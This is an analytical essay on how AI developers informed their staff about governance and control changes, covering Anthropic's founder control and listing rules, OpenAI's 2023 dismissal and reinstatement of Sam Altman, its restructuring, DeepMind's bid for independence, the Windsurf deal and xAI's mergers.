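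Investors' returns under such structures do not settle the argument. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures suggest that founder control need not be bad for shareholders, but they do not measure safety, and strong companies may find it easier to impose unequal votes.

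The dispute over founder control is also separate from the one over disclosure. Anthropic could have published the trust agreement in 2023 and still given its founders a majority in 2026. loops argued that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should let the public see who governs it. Anthropic's reasons for founder control don't address that argument, and the October filing made the agreement public without stopping a record stock sale. Publishing the founders' plan in the summer may not have been as harmless, since the company was still working out its terms.

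### What a listing changes

A listed company must publicly disclose many governance and control decisions. It has four business days to report a change of control, the departure of a director or chief executive, or a signed merger agreement. Before a stockholder vote, it must publish a proxy statement that explains the proposals. Employees who own no stock can read these documents on the SEC's website, and the waivers and proxies in their colleagues' contracts don't affect what the company must disclose.

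Listing also gives stockholders earlier notice of some decisions made by written consent. If the hypothetical founder's company were private, her 52.6% would let her approve a merger alone, with notice to the others afterwards. Because the company is listed, it would have to send the other voting stockholders an information statement at least 20 days before the merger took effect. The founder would still win, but her staff would have that time to object, find allies or resign.

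Listing also makes it easier for stockholders in a public benefit corporation to sue. Before a company is listed, stockholders must together own 2% of the shares to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public purpose. For Anthropic, 2% was worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation that Business Standard gives for May. After listing, $2 million of stock is enough, and a handful of long-serving employees could own that much.

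In the months before a listing, though, a company has legal reasons to tell its staff less. It may not offer stock to the public before it files a registration statement, and regulators can treat upbeat publicity as an offer. Anthropic published its June announcement under Rule 135, which exempts notices limited to a few basic facts. Leaked internal messages carry a similar risk. In August 2011, shortly before Groupon's listing, its chief executive sent staff a memo defending the company's finances. The memo reached the press, and Groupon had to address it in its prospectus.

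These limits apply only to selling stock, so a memo explaining that the founders want a majority of the votes would carry little risk if it didn't forecast profits or praise the shares. The SEC also lets companies sound out large institutional investors privately before an offering. That permission does not cover staff, so a cautious lawyer may let the company tell a fund manager more about its plans than it tells its own engineers.

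After the listing, insider-trading law becomes the main constraint. American law does not forbid a company from telling its employees about a merger early, and it has nothing like the European test of strict necessity. But anyone who learns of the merger must not trade on that information or pass it to someone who will. Companies usually respond by barring informed staff from trading until the news is out. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, after years with few chances to sell. Many of them would resent losing the next chance because of a board matter they had not asked to hear about.

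If the hypothetical founder told all her staff in March, none of them could safely sell stock until the announcement in June, and traders might guess that something was happening. If she told only a staff panel of 11, only those 11 would have to stop trading.

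## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff had no works council, no elected director and no vote on who ran the company, but they helped to overturn the dismissal within five days by threatening to leave together.

In 2023, two years before its restructuring, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so investors such as Microsoft could not vote them out. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

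### What the directors knew

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

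Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of lawyers questioning him in October 2025, he said he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. When he took his concerns to the three outside directors, they asked for supporting screenshots. He compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another, and wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She and Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

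Toner testified that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, not any one offence (Fortune, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

One complaint directly concerned safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from this review, Business Insider reported in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Murati said Altman had made such a claim to her. Asked under oath whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Altman told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted the misunderstandings, California Insider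 reported.

The directors had not checked much of this. Sutskever accepted Murati's account of what the company's lawyer had said about GPT-4 Turbo and did not ask the lawyer himself. In his memo he suggested other people the board could talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had. He came to think that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

He feared a leak, so he sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Few boards have a better reason for confidentiality, since Altman had authority over the staff and close ties to investors, and a single loyal employee on a staff panel could have warned him the same day.

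This reason no longer applied once the board had dismissed him, so the testimony explains the later silence less well. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever complained in court that his colleagues had accepted poor legal advice, but it does not describe the advice. Giving detailed reasons could also have exposed Murati as a source when the directors needed her to lead the company.

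### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). They announced the decision on Friday in a post on OpenAI's website, giving as the reason that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. Most staff therefore learned of Altman's dismissal at the same time as the public, and the reason given was too vague for them to check.

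Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a message on Saturday that the chief executive's removal was not due to "malfeasance" or any problem with OpenAI's finances, business, safety or security, but to a "breakdown in communication" (Fortune, 2023). The message may have calmed some fears, but it gave employees who cared about safety no reason to support the board.

McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were meanwhile calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

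Senior managers asked the board to justify its decision more fully. Murati was among those who pressed the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). At one meeting, executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer had a serious basis, since a nonprofit founded to make AI benefit humanity need not preserve its business in all circumstances. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these were extreme enough. Staff who did not know why the board had acted could hardly judge whether they were, and two days later they quoted Toner's remark against the directors.

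The directors also discussed an unannounced change of control that weekend. Sutskever testified that they received a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. This might have shocked OpenAI's staff even more than the chief executive's removal. Sutskever joined a call about the proposal with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He opposed the merger but remembered the other directors as much more supportive. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

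By Sunday night Murati no longer supported the board. She texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night. The board chose Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them.

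On Monday the staff published a letter to the board objecting to how the directors had dismissed Altman and replaced Murati. They complained that the leadership had repeatedly asked for specific facts but received no written evidence. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They wanted the whole board to resign, new independent directors to take over, and Altman and Brockman to return, and said they might go to Microsoft otherwise.

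By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, after colleagues had pressed him all weekend to change his mind, and he publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

### How the board gave way

The directors were at first willing to test whether staff would really leave. Shear was serving as chief executive, and on Monday night a manager asked employees in a memo to be patient while talks continued. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

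Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The offer made the threat to leave more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella said he made the offer because employees were already planning to quit, and he did not want them to found a new company or join a rival. Both accounts can be true. The staff's plans prompted the offer, which then made leaving much less risky. In Hirschman's terms, easier exit strengthened the employees' voice.

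Pressure was also building from investors, who were exploring legal action, and from rivals, who were trying to recruit the researchers. Marc Benioff, who ran the software company Salesforce, offered to match their pay. The letter may therefore have been less decisive than its 747 signatures suggest, but it seems unlikely that the board would have given way to investors alone, who had no votes.

Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman resigned, Courthouse News reported. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the economist Larry Summers and the technology executive Bret Taylor, who became chair. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. The staff had won his return as chief executive, but they had demanded that all four directors leave.

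Microsoft was also involved in choosing the new directors. WIRED reported that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, although he described Microsoft's input as suggestions. Taylor pointed out in court that the outgoing board formally appointed the new directors.

### What WilmerHale found and what staff were given

On 30 November Taylor (2023) announced that he had sent a letter to "the OpenAI community". In his accompanying post, he promised to stabilise the company, build a better-qualified board and improve its procedures, but did not say why the old board had acted.

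A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December to review Altman's dismissal and his and Brockman's removal from the board. According to OpenAI, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. The company published a summary of the review three months later, when it announced that the new board had full confidence in both men.

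According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the board's original post had accurately described the decision and its rationale, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the board could dismiss him but did not have to. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

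Staff learned little more from the summary about why Altman was dismissed than Lightcap had already told them. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust (Fortune, 2024). The summary did not mention Sutskever's memo or the disputed safety clearance.

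OpenAI has published no full report, and it is unclear from its announcement whether WilmerHale wrote one. The company says only that the lawyers "briefed the Special Committee several times", which they could have done orally. There is no public sign that employees received more than the summary. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Musk, testified that the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened troubled her more than the directors' departure.

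Secrecy was easier to justify here than in November. Employees might not have spoken freely to WilmerHale if they had expected colleagues to read their words, and Altman could fairly object to untested accusations being published. But a summary can protect witnesses and still state the main accusations and which of them the evidence supported. The committee's position was also delicate, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but staff had to take that independence on trust.

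Along with the summary, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. This made it easier for staff to raise concerns with directors, but it did not require the board to explain its decisions to them.

### Three readings of the revolt

On a sympathetic reading, the staff acted as a check on a board that would not explain itself. The directors had dismissed the chief executive on partly second-hand evidence, without hearing his side, and then refused to give details to the employees affected. Murati testified that the directors had not followed "a process that could be trusted". Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Even Nadella, whose company had agreed to invest up to $13 billion, said he never got a clear explanation.

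The letter supports this reading only in part. Employees who mainly wanted an explanation could have asked for the evidence, an independent inquiry and a pause until the inquiry finished. The signatories complained about the missing evidence but demanded Altman's return without waiting for it. They had found that the board's process was poor, but this did not show that Altman had been honest.

On a harsher reading, the staff undid a safety check because they did not know what it was for. The nonprofit board existed partly to resist commercial pressure, which it could not do if the chief executive misinformed it. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about trusting what he told them, at a time when they expected the risks from AI to grow.

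This can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. A director might think GPT-4 Turbo was safe and still object if the chief executive misreported its safety review, because the next model might not be safe. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, similarly said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers had their facts right.

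Later events give this reading some support. Nadella said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" for the new board because he did not think the challenge was safety. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded both of its teams working on long-term safety. But nobody can know whether the old board would have kept them, and Sutskever, who helped lead one of the teams, left OpenAI shortly before that team was disbanded.

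The evidence is strong that staff lacked reasons for the removal, but much weaker that reasons would have changed their minds, because the two employees who knew most both signed the letter. Murati had supplied the screenshots and heard the board's case in full, and Sutskever had written the memo. Their concern was OpenAI's survival, and neither signed because someone had proved the accusations false. Sutskever told the court he did not want the company to be destroyed, and Murati thought it was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

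Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, gave a similar explanation. She signed because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She later worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones. Her signature therefore added to the demand for Altman's return but was not evidence that she trusted his judgement more than the board's. There is no way to tell how many of the other 746 signatories had similar reasons.

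The least flattering interpretation is that staff were protecting their money. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and nearly 800 staff stood to profit, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. In an invented example, an employee hopes to sell $2 million of shares, and thinks the sale has a 90% chance of going ahead with Altman in charge and a 20% chance without him. His return would be worth $1.4 million to her on average. An explanation might not have helped, because nothing in Sutskever's memo would have changed how much she stood to gain.

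Staff may plausibly have threatened to leave to protect their shares, but protecting their jobs is a less plausible motive, since Microsoft had promised to hire everyone and rivals were eager to recruit them. Leaving for Microsoft could have made their OpenAI shares worth far less, so the threat protected the shares only if the board gave way before staff carried it out. The board did so, but the same could have happened if money had played no part.

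Sutskever denied worrying that weekend about losing his equity. His lawyer would not let him say what it was worth then, but in 2026 it was worth about $7 billion. No one seems to have systematically asked the signatories why they signed, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time discouraged departing employees from criticising the company. Individuals' public statements may therefore be a poor guide to why the others signed.

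The evidence suggests that each motive moved some of the staff, but that by Monday the wish to keep the company together outweighed them all. Whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman on Friday was no longer the main question, because employees now had to choose between an OpenAI led by him and one that might be empty within a week. A safety researcher, an engineer with shares to sell and a manager angry about the process could all make the same choice. The staff had great power over the outcome, but the letter is weak evidence of whether they would use that power for safety.

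### If the board had given its reasons on Friday

We can only guess what would have happened if the directors had explained themselves at once. On Friday they could have published a page of specific complaints: that Altman had misreported a safety clearance, that the board had not known about ChatGPT's release in advance, and that senior executives had described a pattern of deception. They could also have announced an independent inquiry, with Altman on leave until it finished.

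Such a statement would have made it harder for others to supply their own explanations. Field recalls that the vague announcement immediately set off conspiracy theories online. One popular story was that directors worried about AI risk had acted out of ideology. *OpenAI #12*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), calls this a false narrative that Altman's allies did much to spread. Some people would have supported Altman whatever the board published. Zilis, who had raised concerns about him herself, sent him a message of support even as she admitted, "I have no idea what's going on".

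The statement would not have needed to persuade everyone, because people watched each other before signing. In a hypothetical case where 300 employees would have signed regardless, another 250 once they saw 250 names, and the last 197 once they saw 500, all 747 sign. If the board's reasons had persuaded 40 of the first 300 not to sign, the letter would still have reached 707 names. If they had persuaded 60, it would have stopped at 240. A small difference in how convincing the explanation was could have determined whether there was a mass revolt, so it is probably a mistake to be confident about the result.

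Altman would have disputed the board's published reasons, and because the board had not held a full inquiry, he might well have found mistakes. One proven error could have discredited the rest. The directors might have faced a defamation claim, and employees would still have had shares to sell. Microsoft would probably have made its offer anyway, since Nadella's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company by Saturday.

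Murati could have made the biggest difference, because she was the interim chief executive, staff knew her, and she could have confirmed parts of the board's account from her own experience. But according to Toner, she would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and she showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said that she had criticised Altman's management but wanted him to remain chief executive, and that she did not trust the board's process.

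If the board had given staff its reasons early, the revolt would most likely have been slower and smaller, with more staff asking for an inquiry and fewer for Altman's immediate return. The board might then have had time to negotiate, perhaps over a return with stronger oversight. Altman would probably still have come back eventually unless Murati had publicly backed the board.

The directors could have learned some of this before they acted. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", and almost any team leader could have told him he was wrong. Asking many employees a week earlier would have risked warning Altman. But before signing on Thursday, the directors could at least have asked Murati, who already knew most of the secret, whether she would defend the decision to the staff, and waited if she said no.

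## What staff were told when AI developers changed hands or structure

OpenAI's staff could undo the chief executive's dismissal in 2023 because a board can rehire someone quickly. A merger or a new corporate structure is much harder to reverse, so staff need to hear about it sooner if they want to influence it. At DeepMind, OpenAI, Windsurf and xAI, some staff heard of a plan years before its outcome, and others heard only when the deal was done. Some of what staff heard early never happened, so hearing early did not always leave them better off.

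### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, an independent London laboratory, in January 2014 for around $650 million. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google's summary of a 2019 profile in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*. The contract was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's technology. If DeepMind built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, an ethics board would have sole control of it. The board's membership was never clear.

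When Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, Demis Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as Google's self-driving car unit later did. Alphabet executives objected that AI was too strategically important to give up and that DeepMind had only one customer, Google. Hassabis kept trying, and at a retreat in Scotland in 2017, he and other leaders told staff that they planned to break away from Google.

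This was early notice of a control decision, about four years before the outcome. The plan also had a safety rationale. The founders suggested a nonprofit legal structure because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, citing Parmy Olson's reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*. But the decision belonged to Google, which owned DeepMind outright. Google replied that nonprofit status made no sense after all the money it had put in, and DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone. Anyone who stayed after the retreat because they expected to work for an independent laboratory was relying on a plan that needed Google's approval.

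In late April 2021, about three weeks before the *Journal* reported the news, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). He added that an ethics board composed mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, was already on the board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join.

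There is no public sign that DeepMind's staff tried to reverse the decision. They had little leverage unless they were prepared to leave in large numbers. Some may not have minded the decision, since DeepMind said it still had "operational autonomy". It is unclear what became of the earlier ethics board. Safety researchers had more reason to ask about the board than about DeepMind's legal form, because the board was supposed to decide what happened to the most dangerous technology DeepMind might build.

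The question of independence came back in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes shocked employees in London who wondered whether he had been promoted or demoted and whether power was moving to California. In messages Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis told staff he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", and Sundar Pichai said he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. Neither explained why nobody would succeed Hassabis as chief executive. The three engineers who spoke to Nolan about the change saw the lack of a successor as the important part, because they thought DeepMind was losing its independence. Google disputed this and said the unit would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

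One engineer called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. Another said Google had already been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. A company that announces every major decision can still leave its staff poorly informed if control shifts through many small changes that don't seem worth announcing.

### OpenAI's attempt to leave nonprofit control

The 2023 crisis made investors reluctant to keep funding a company controlled by a nonprofit, and OpenAI began planning to end that control over the business. In September 2024 Sam Altman told a company-wide meeting that the structure would change the following year, as Hays (2024) reported in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company’s non-profit corporate structure will change*. OpenAI did not publicly confirm the plan until 27 December, according to Fortune (2024).

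Staff thus got official word about 15 weeks before the public did, although anyone could read about the meeting within days. The board had not made a final decision when staff were told, and still had not when the Associated Press described the plan in ABC News' *OpenAI looks to shift away from nonprofit roots*. Of the four companies, only DeepMind told its staff about a plan further in advance.

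Staff had more trouble checking what they heard. On 25 September Mira Murati and two research executives announced they were leaving. The next day Altman said in public that the departures had nothing to do with the restructuring, and he told a staff meeting that there was no plan to give him a "giant equity stake". Bret Taylor, the board's chair, told CNBC that the directors had discussed giving Altman a stake but no specific figures, according to NBC Boston's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*. The two statements are compatible, since a discussion is not a plan and nobody had defined "giant". But an employee who heard only the denial might not have realised that the board had discussed a stake. Altman received none when the restructuring closed, but nobody at the meeting could have known that in advance.

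The loudest objections came from former employees. On 11 April 2025, twelve of them asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. The twelve included Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who had signed the 2023 letter because she feared Microsoft.

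The judge turned them down. She wrote that the brief made factual assertions and didn't help her with the legal issues she had to resolve at that stage. The decision was awkward for anyone who hopes insiders will inform the courts, because facts about what a company promised and how it behaved are what insiders can supply.

Such facts are more useful to officials who are still investigating. On 23 April, nine former OpenAI employees joined more than 20 other experts in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could sue to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Goldman (2025), the signatories warned that OpenAI would be able to buy its way out of the nonprofit's control.

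On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman wrote to employees that the decision followed discussions with the offices of the two attorneys general and "hearing from civic leaders", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI published the letter, so this time staff learned of the decision at about the same time as everyone else.

### Who changed OpenAI's plan

The attorneys general probably had the largest effect. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told the court in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan, more than three months before the former employees asked to be heard. Even a delay could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its investment by that much if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. Altman's letter also credited the attorneys general, but this is weaker evidence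 than it seems, because OpenAI still needed the two officials not to object to its revised plan and so had a reason to flatter them. It had no such reason to credit Musk, whom it was fighting in court, or former employees who had accused it of betrayal.

Musk's lawsuit added some pressure. In March 2025 the judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued, but she offered an early trial, so investors had to consider that a court might later undo the deal. A month earlier, Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The directors rejected the bid, but it weakened any argument they could make that control of OpenAI was worth little. Campaigners mattered too, and the "civic leaders" in Altman's letter probably included some of them. Since January, a coalition of Californian charities and community groups had been pressing the state's attorney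 general to act.

Former staff most likely had a smaller effect, mainly through the officials they wrote to. Their open letter came 12 days before the reversal, which was enough time to strengthen an official's resolve but hardly enough to negotiate the structure of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The letter depended more on its recipients, the attorneys general, than on the nine former employees, without whom it would still have had more than 20 signatories. Other signatories, such as law professors, could explain what a nonprofit owes the public, but the nine could have added how OpenAI's leaders talked about the nonprofit to their own staff.

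The views of current staff are the hardest to assess. They published nothing like the 2023 letter, when 747 employees had threatened to leave within three days. Many stood to gain from the restructuring, which replaced their claims on capped profits with ordinary stock. Some may have argued against the plan in private or spoken to the attorneys general in confidence.

The final terms of October 2025 were a compromise. OpenAI got a conventional share structure that investors could accept, and the nonprofit kept its power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The attorneys general secured further conditions:

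- On matters of safety and security, directors of the business may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

The notice condition gives a public official much of what advocates of disclosure want for staff. The published conditions gave employees no equivalent right.

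### Windsurf's weekend

Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, was much smaller than the other three developers and depended heavily on models from larger ones. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI was in talks to buy it. Staff went into a company-wide meeting on Friday 11 July, most of them expecting to hear that the sale had gone through.

Jeff Wang, who had been Windsurf's head of business and was now its interim chief executive, told staff at a meeting that the OpenAI deal had collapsed. Google DeepMind was hiring the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the top researchers. Wang later called the mood at the meeting "very bleak", according to TechCrunch's *Windsurf CEO opens up about ‘very bleak’ mood before Cognition deal*.

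Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and several years' pay for the people it hired, EMARKETER reports. Google did not buy any shares, so staff who owned stock had no right to the vote, notice or part of the price that a merger could have given them. Windsurf could lose its leaders and many of its best researchers without changing owners.

On Monday another coding start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf, including the product, the brand and the intellectual property. TBPN Digest's *Windsurf's wild weekend* (2025) reports that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds. Start-up employees usually earn their stock gradually and get none until they have worked for a year. Cognition waived that first-year condition and sped up the rest of the schedule, so someone who had joined eight months earlier received stock for at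 least those eight months instead of none.

Staff were in a much better position on Monday than on Friday, but it is unclear how much they influenced the outcome. Wang and his colleagues negotiated the sale, and no elected staff representative took part. The possibility that staff would leave probably helped, because Cognition was buying a product that needed people who understood it, and any of them could have accepted another job that weekend. This leverage did not last, and about three weeks later Cognition cut 30 jobs and offered the remaining 200 or so people a payment to leave, The Information reported.

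If Mohan had told everyone on the Wednesday before, staff could have asked for a share of Google's payment or started looking for a buyer two days sooner. They could also have wrecked the Google deal by talking about it, and since the OpenAI deal was already failing, they might have ended up with neither. A manager who kept quiet to avoid this might have been acting in the staff's interest as well as his own. But staff had no way to tell whether he was, and Mohan, who made the decision, was about to start a new job at Google.

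None of these reports mentions a dispute over safety at Windsurf, so the case is better evidence of how fast control of an AI company can change than of how staff would respond to a dangerous new owner.

### xAI's two mergers

Elon Musk was on both sides of each of xAI's mergers. On Friday 28 March 2025, he announced on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, that xAI had acquired the network. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, net of about $12 billion of debt. There appears to be no public account of what he told either company's staff beforehand.

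By early 2026 xAI had billions of dollars in debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue compared with SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Its chatbot had also drawn regulators' attention by spreading sexualised images. SpaceX bought xAI on Monday 2 February. Bloomberg reported the deal that day, employees received a memo valuing the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and Musk confirmed the purchase on SpaceX's website (Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026)).

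xAI also sent its staff a list of questions and answers. Briefly's *XAI shares Q&A with staff on what they can expect* summarises it. The company told employees that its mission was "unchanged", that details about their shares would follow, and that they could not use SpaceX's internal websites or work directly with its staff without approval. This was useful to someone wondering what to do on Tuesday morning. The company also said that it would not be changing its name anytime soon, yet three months later Musk said he would dissolve xAI into SpaceX. He may not have planned this in February. Still, an employee who stayed because she wanted to work for a distinct AI company had received an assurance that lasted about three months.

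According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), two co-founders and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks around the time of the merger, by which point half of the founding team had gone. One of the co-founders was Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. There is little evidence that they left in protest against the merger. Ba thanked Musk in his farewell post, and some of the others may have decided to leave before SpaceX made its purchase.

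Musk responded to the co-founders' departures by reorganising xAI. He explained the new structure at a staff meeting on 11 February and then posted the meeting on X, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Few chief executives make their staff meetings public, but this one took place nine days after the sale, and Musk used it to tell employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration".

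Earlier notice might have made little difference at xAI. Musk had the final say over both companies, so employees could not have threatened him with a rival bidder or a hostile vote. Their only real leverage was to leave together before the deal closed, but those who left did so one at a time.

### Comparing the cases

| | What was decided | When staff learned, and from whom | What staff did | What changed |
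|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2015–2021 | Google refused to make the laboratory independent | Its leaders told them of the plan in 2017 and of its failure in April 2021 | Nothing that became public | A board composed mainly of Google executives began to review the laboratory's work |
| OpenAI, 2024–2025 | The business would leave the nonprofit's control; the board later dropped this | Altman told a meeting in September 2024, before a final decision, and wrote to staff when the plan changed in May 2025 | Former employees went to a court and to two attorneys general; current staff made no joint public objection | The nonprofit kept its power over the board, with added safety conditions |
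| Windsurf, July 2025 | Google hired the leaders, then Cognition bought the company | The interim chief executive told them about Google at a meeting, once the deal was done | Some were upset, but no organised action is known | Staff got better financial terms on Monday, and many faced job cuts or buyouts in August |
| xAI, 2025–2026 | xAI acquired X, then SpaceX acquired xAI | Nothing is known about X; for SpaceX, a memo and a list of answers on the day | Co-founders and researchers left, mostly for unknown reasons | SpaceX took over xAI and later absorbed it |

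In 2017 and in September 2024, staff heard early, while their leaders were describing a plan they wanted but had not yet secured. Leaders may tend to share plans that they expect staff to like or need staff to support. But both plans were also internal reorganisations, while Windsurf and xAI were making deals with other companies. Such deals bring confidentiality agreements and a risk that the other side will walk away.

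An internal change that staff were likely to dislike would help to separate these explanations. One example is Hassabis's departure as chief executive in 2026, which DeepMind's staff heard about only on the day. This fits the idea that leaders share welcome plans early, although Alphabet also had to consider its share price. The founders' special share at Anthropic would be another test if anyone had published when employees first heard of it.

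The early news was also the least reliable. DeepMind never broke away, and OpenAI's nonprofit did not give up control. This is partly unavoidable, since a plan that staff can still influence can also still fail. But early notice is much less useful if it doesn't include who makes the final decision. If Hassabis had told staff at the 2017 retreat that Google could refuse and probably would, they could have planned for a refusal.

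No public evidence shows that current employees changed any of these decisions. This counts against the idea that informed staff will reliably stop a bad change of control. The OpenAI case offers some support for the more modest idea that people who have worked at a company can help officials who have the power to block its plans, though the people who spoke publicly in that case had already left.

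These four cases are a poor guide to how often companies treat their staff well, because reporters are more likely to cover a dispute than a smooth reorganisation. Suppose AI companies make 100 such changes and handle 80 of them well. If reporters cover 5% of the good cases and half of the bad ones, the public will read about four good cases and ten bad ones. Bad cases would then make up 71% of those reported but only 20% of the total.

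DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, in April 2023 may have been one of the smoother changes. Hassabis explained it to staff in a message that the company published the same day under the title *Announcing Google DeepMind*, and there seems to be little public evidence of a dispute over how staff were told. Employees may have been satisfied, or the unhappy ones may not have spoken to reporters. Even the critical accounts rely on few people. Nolan based much of her description of the mood at DeepMind in 2026 on three current employees and one former employee.

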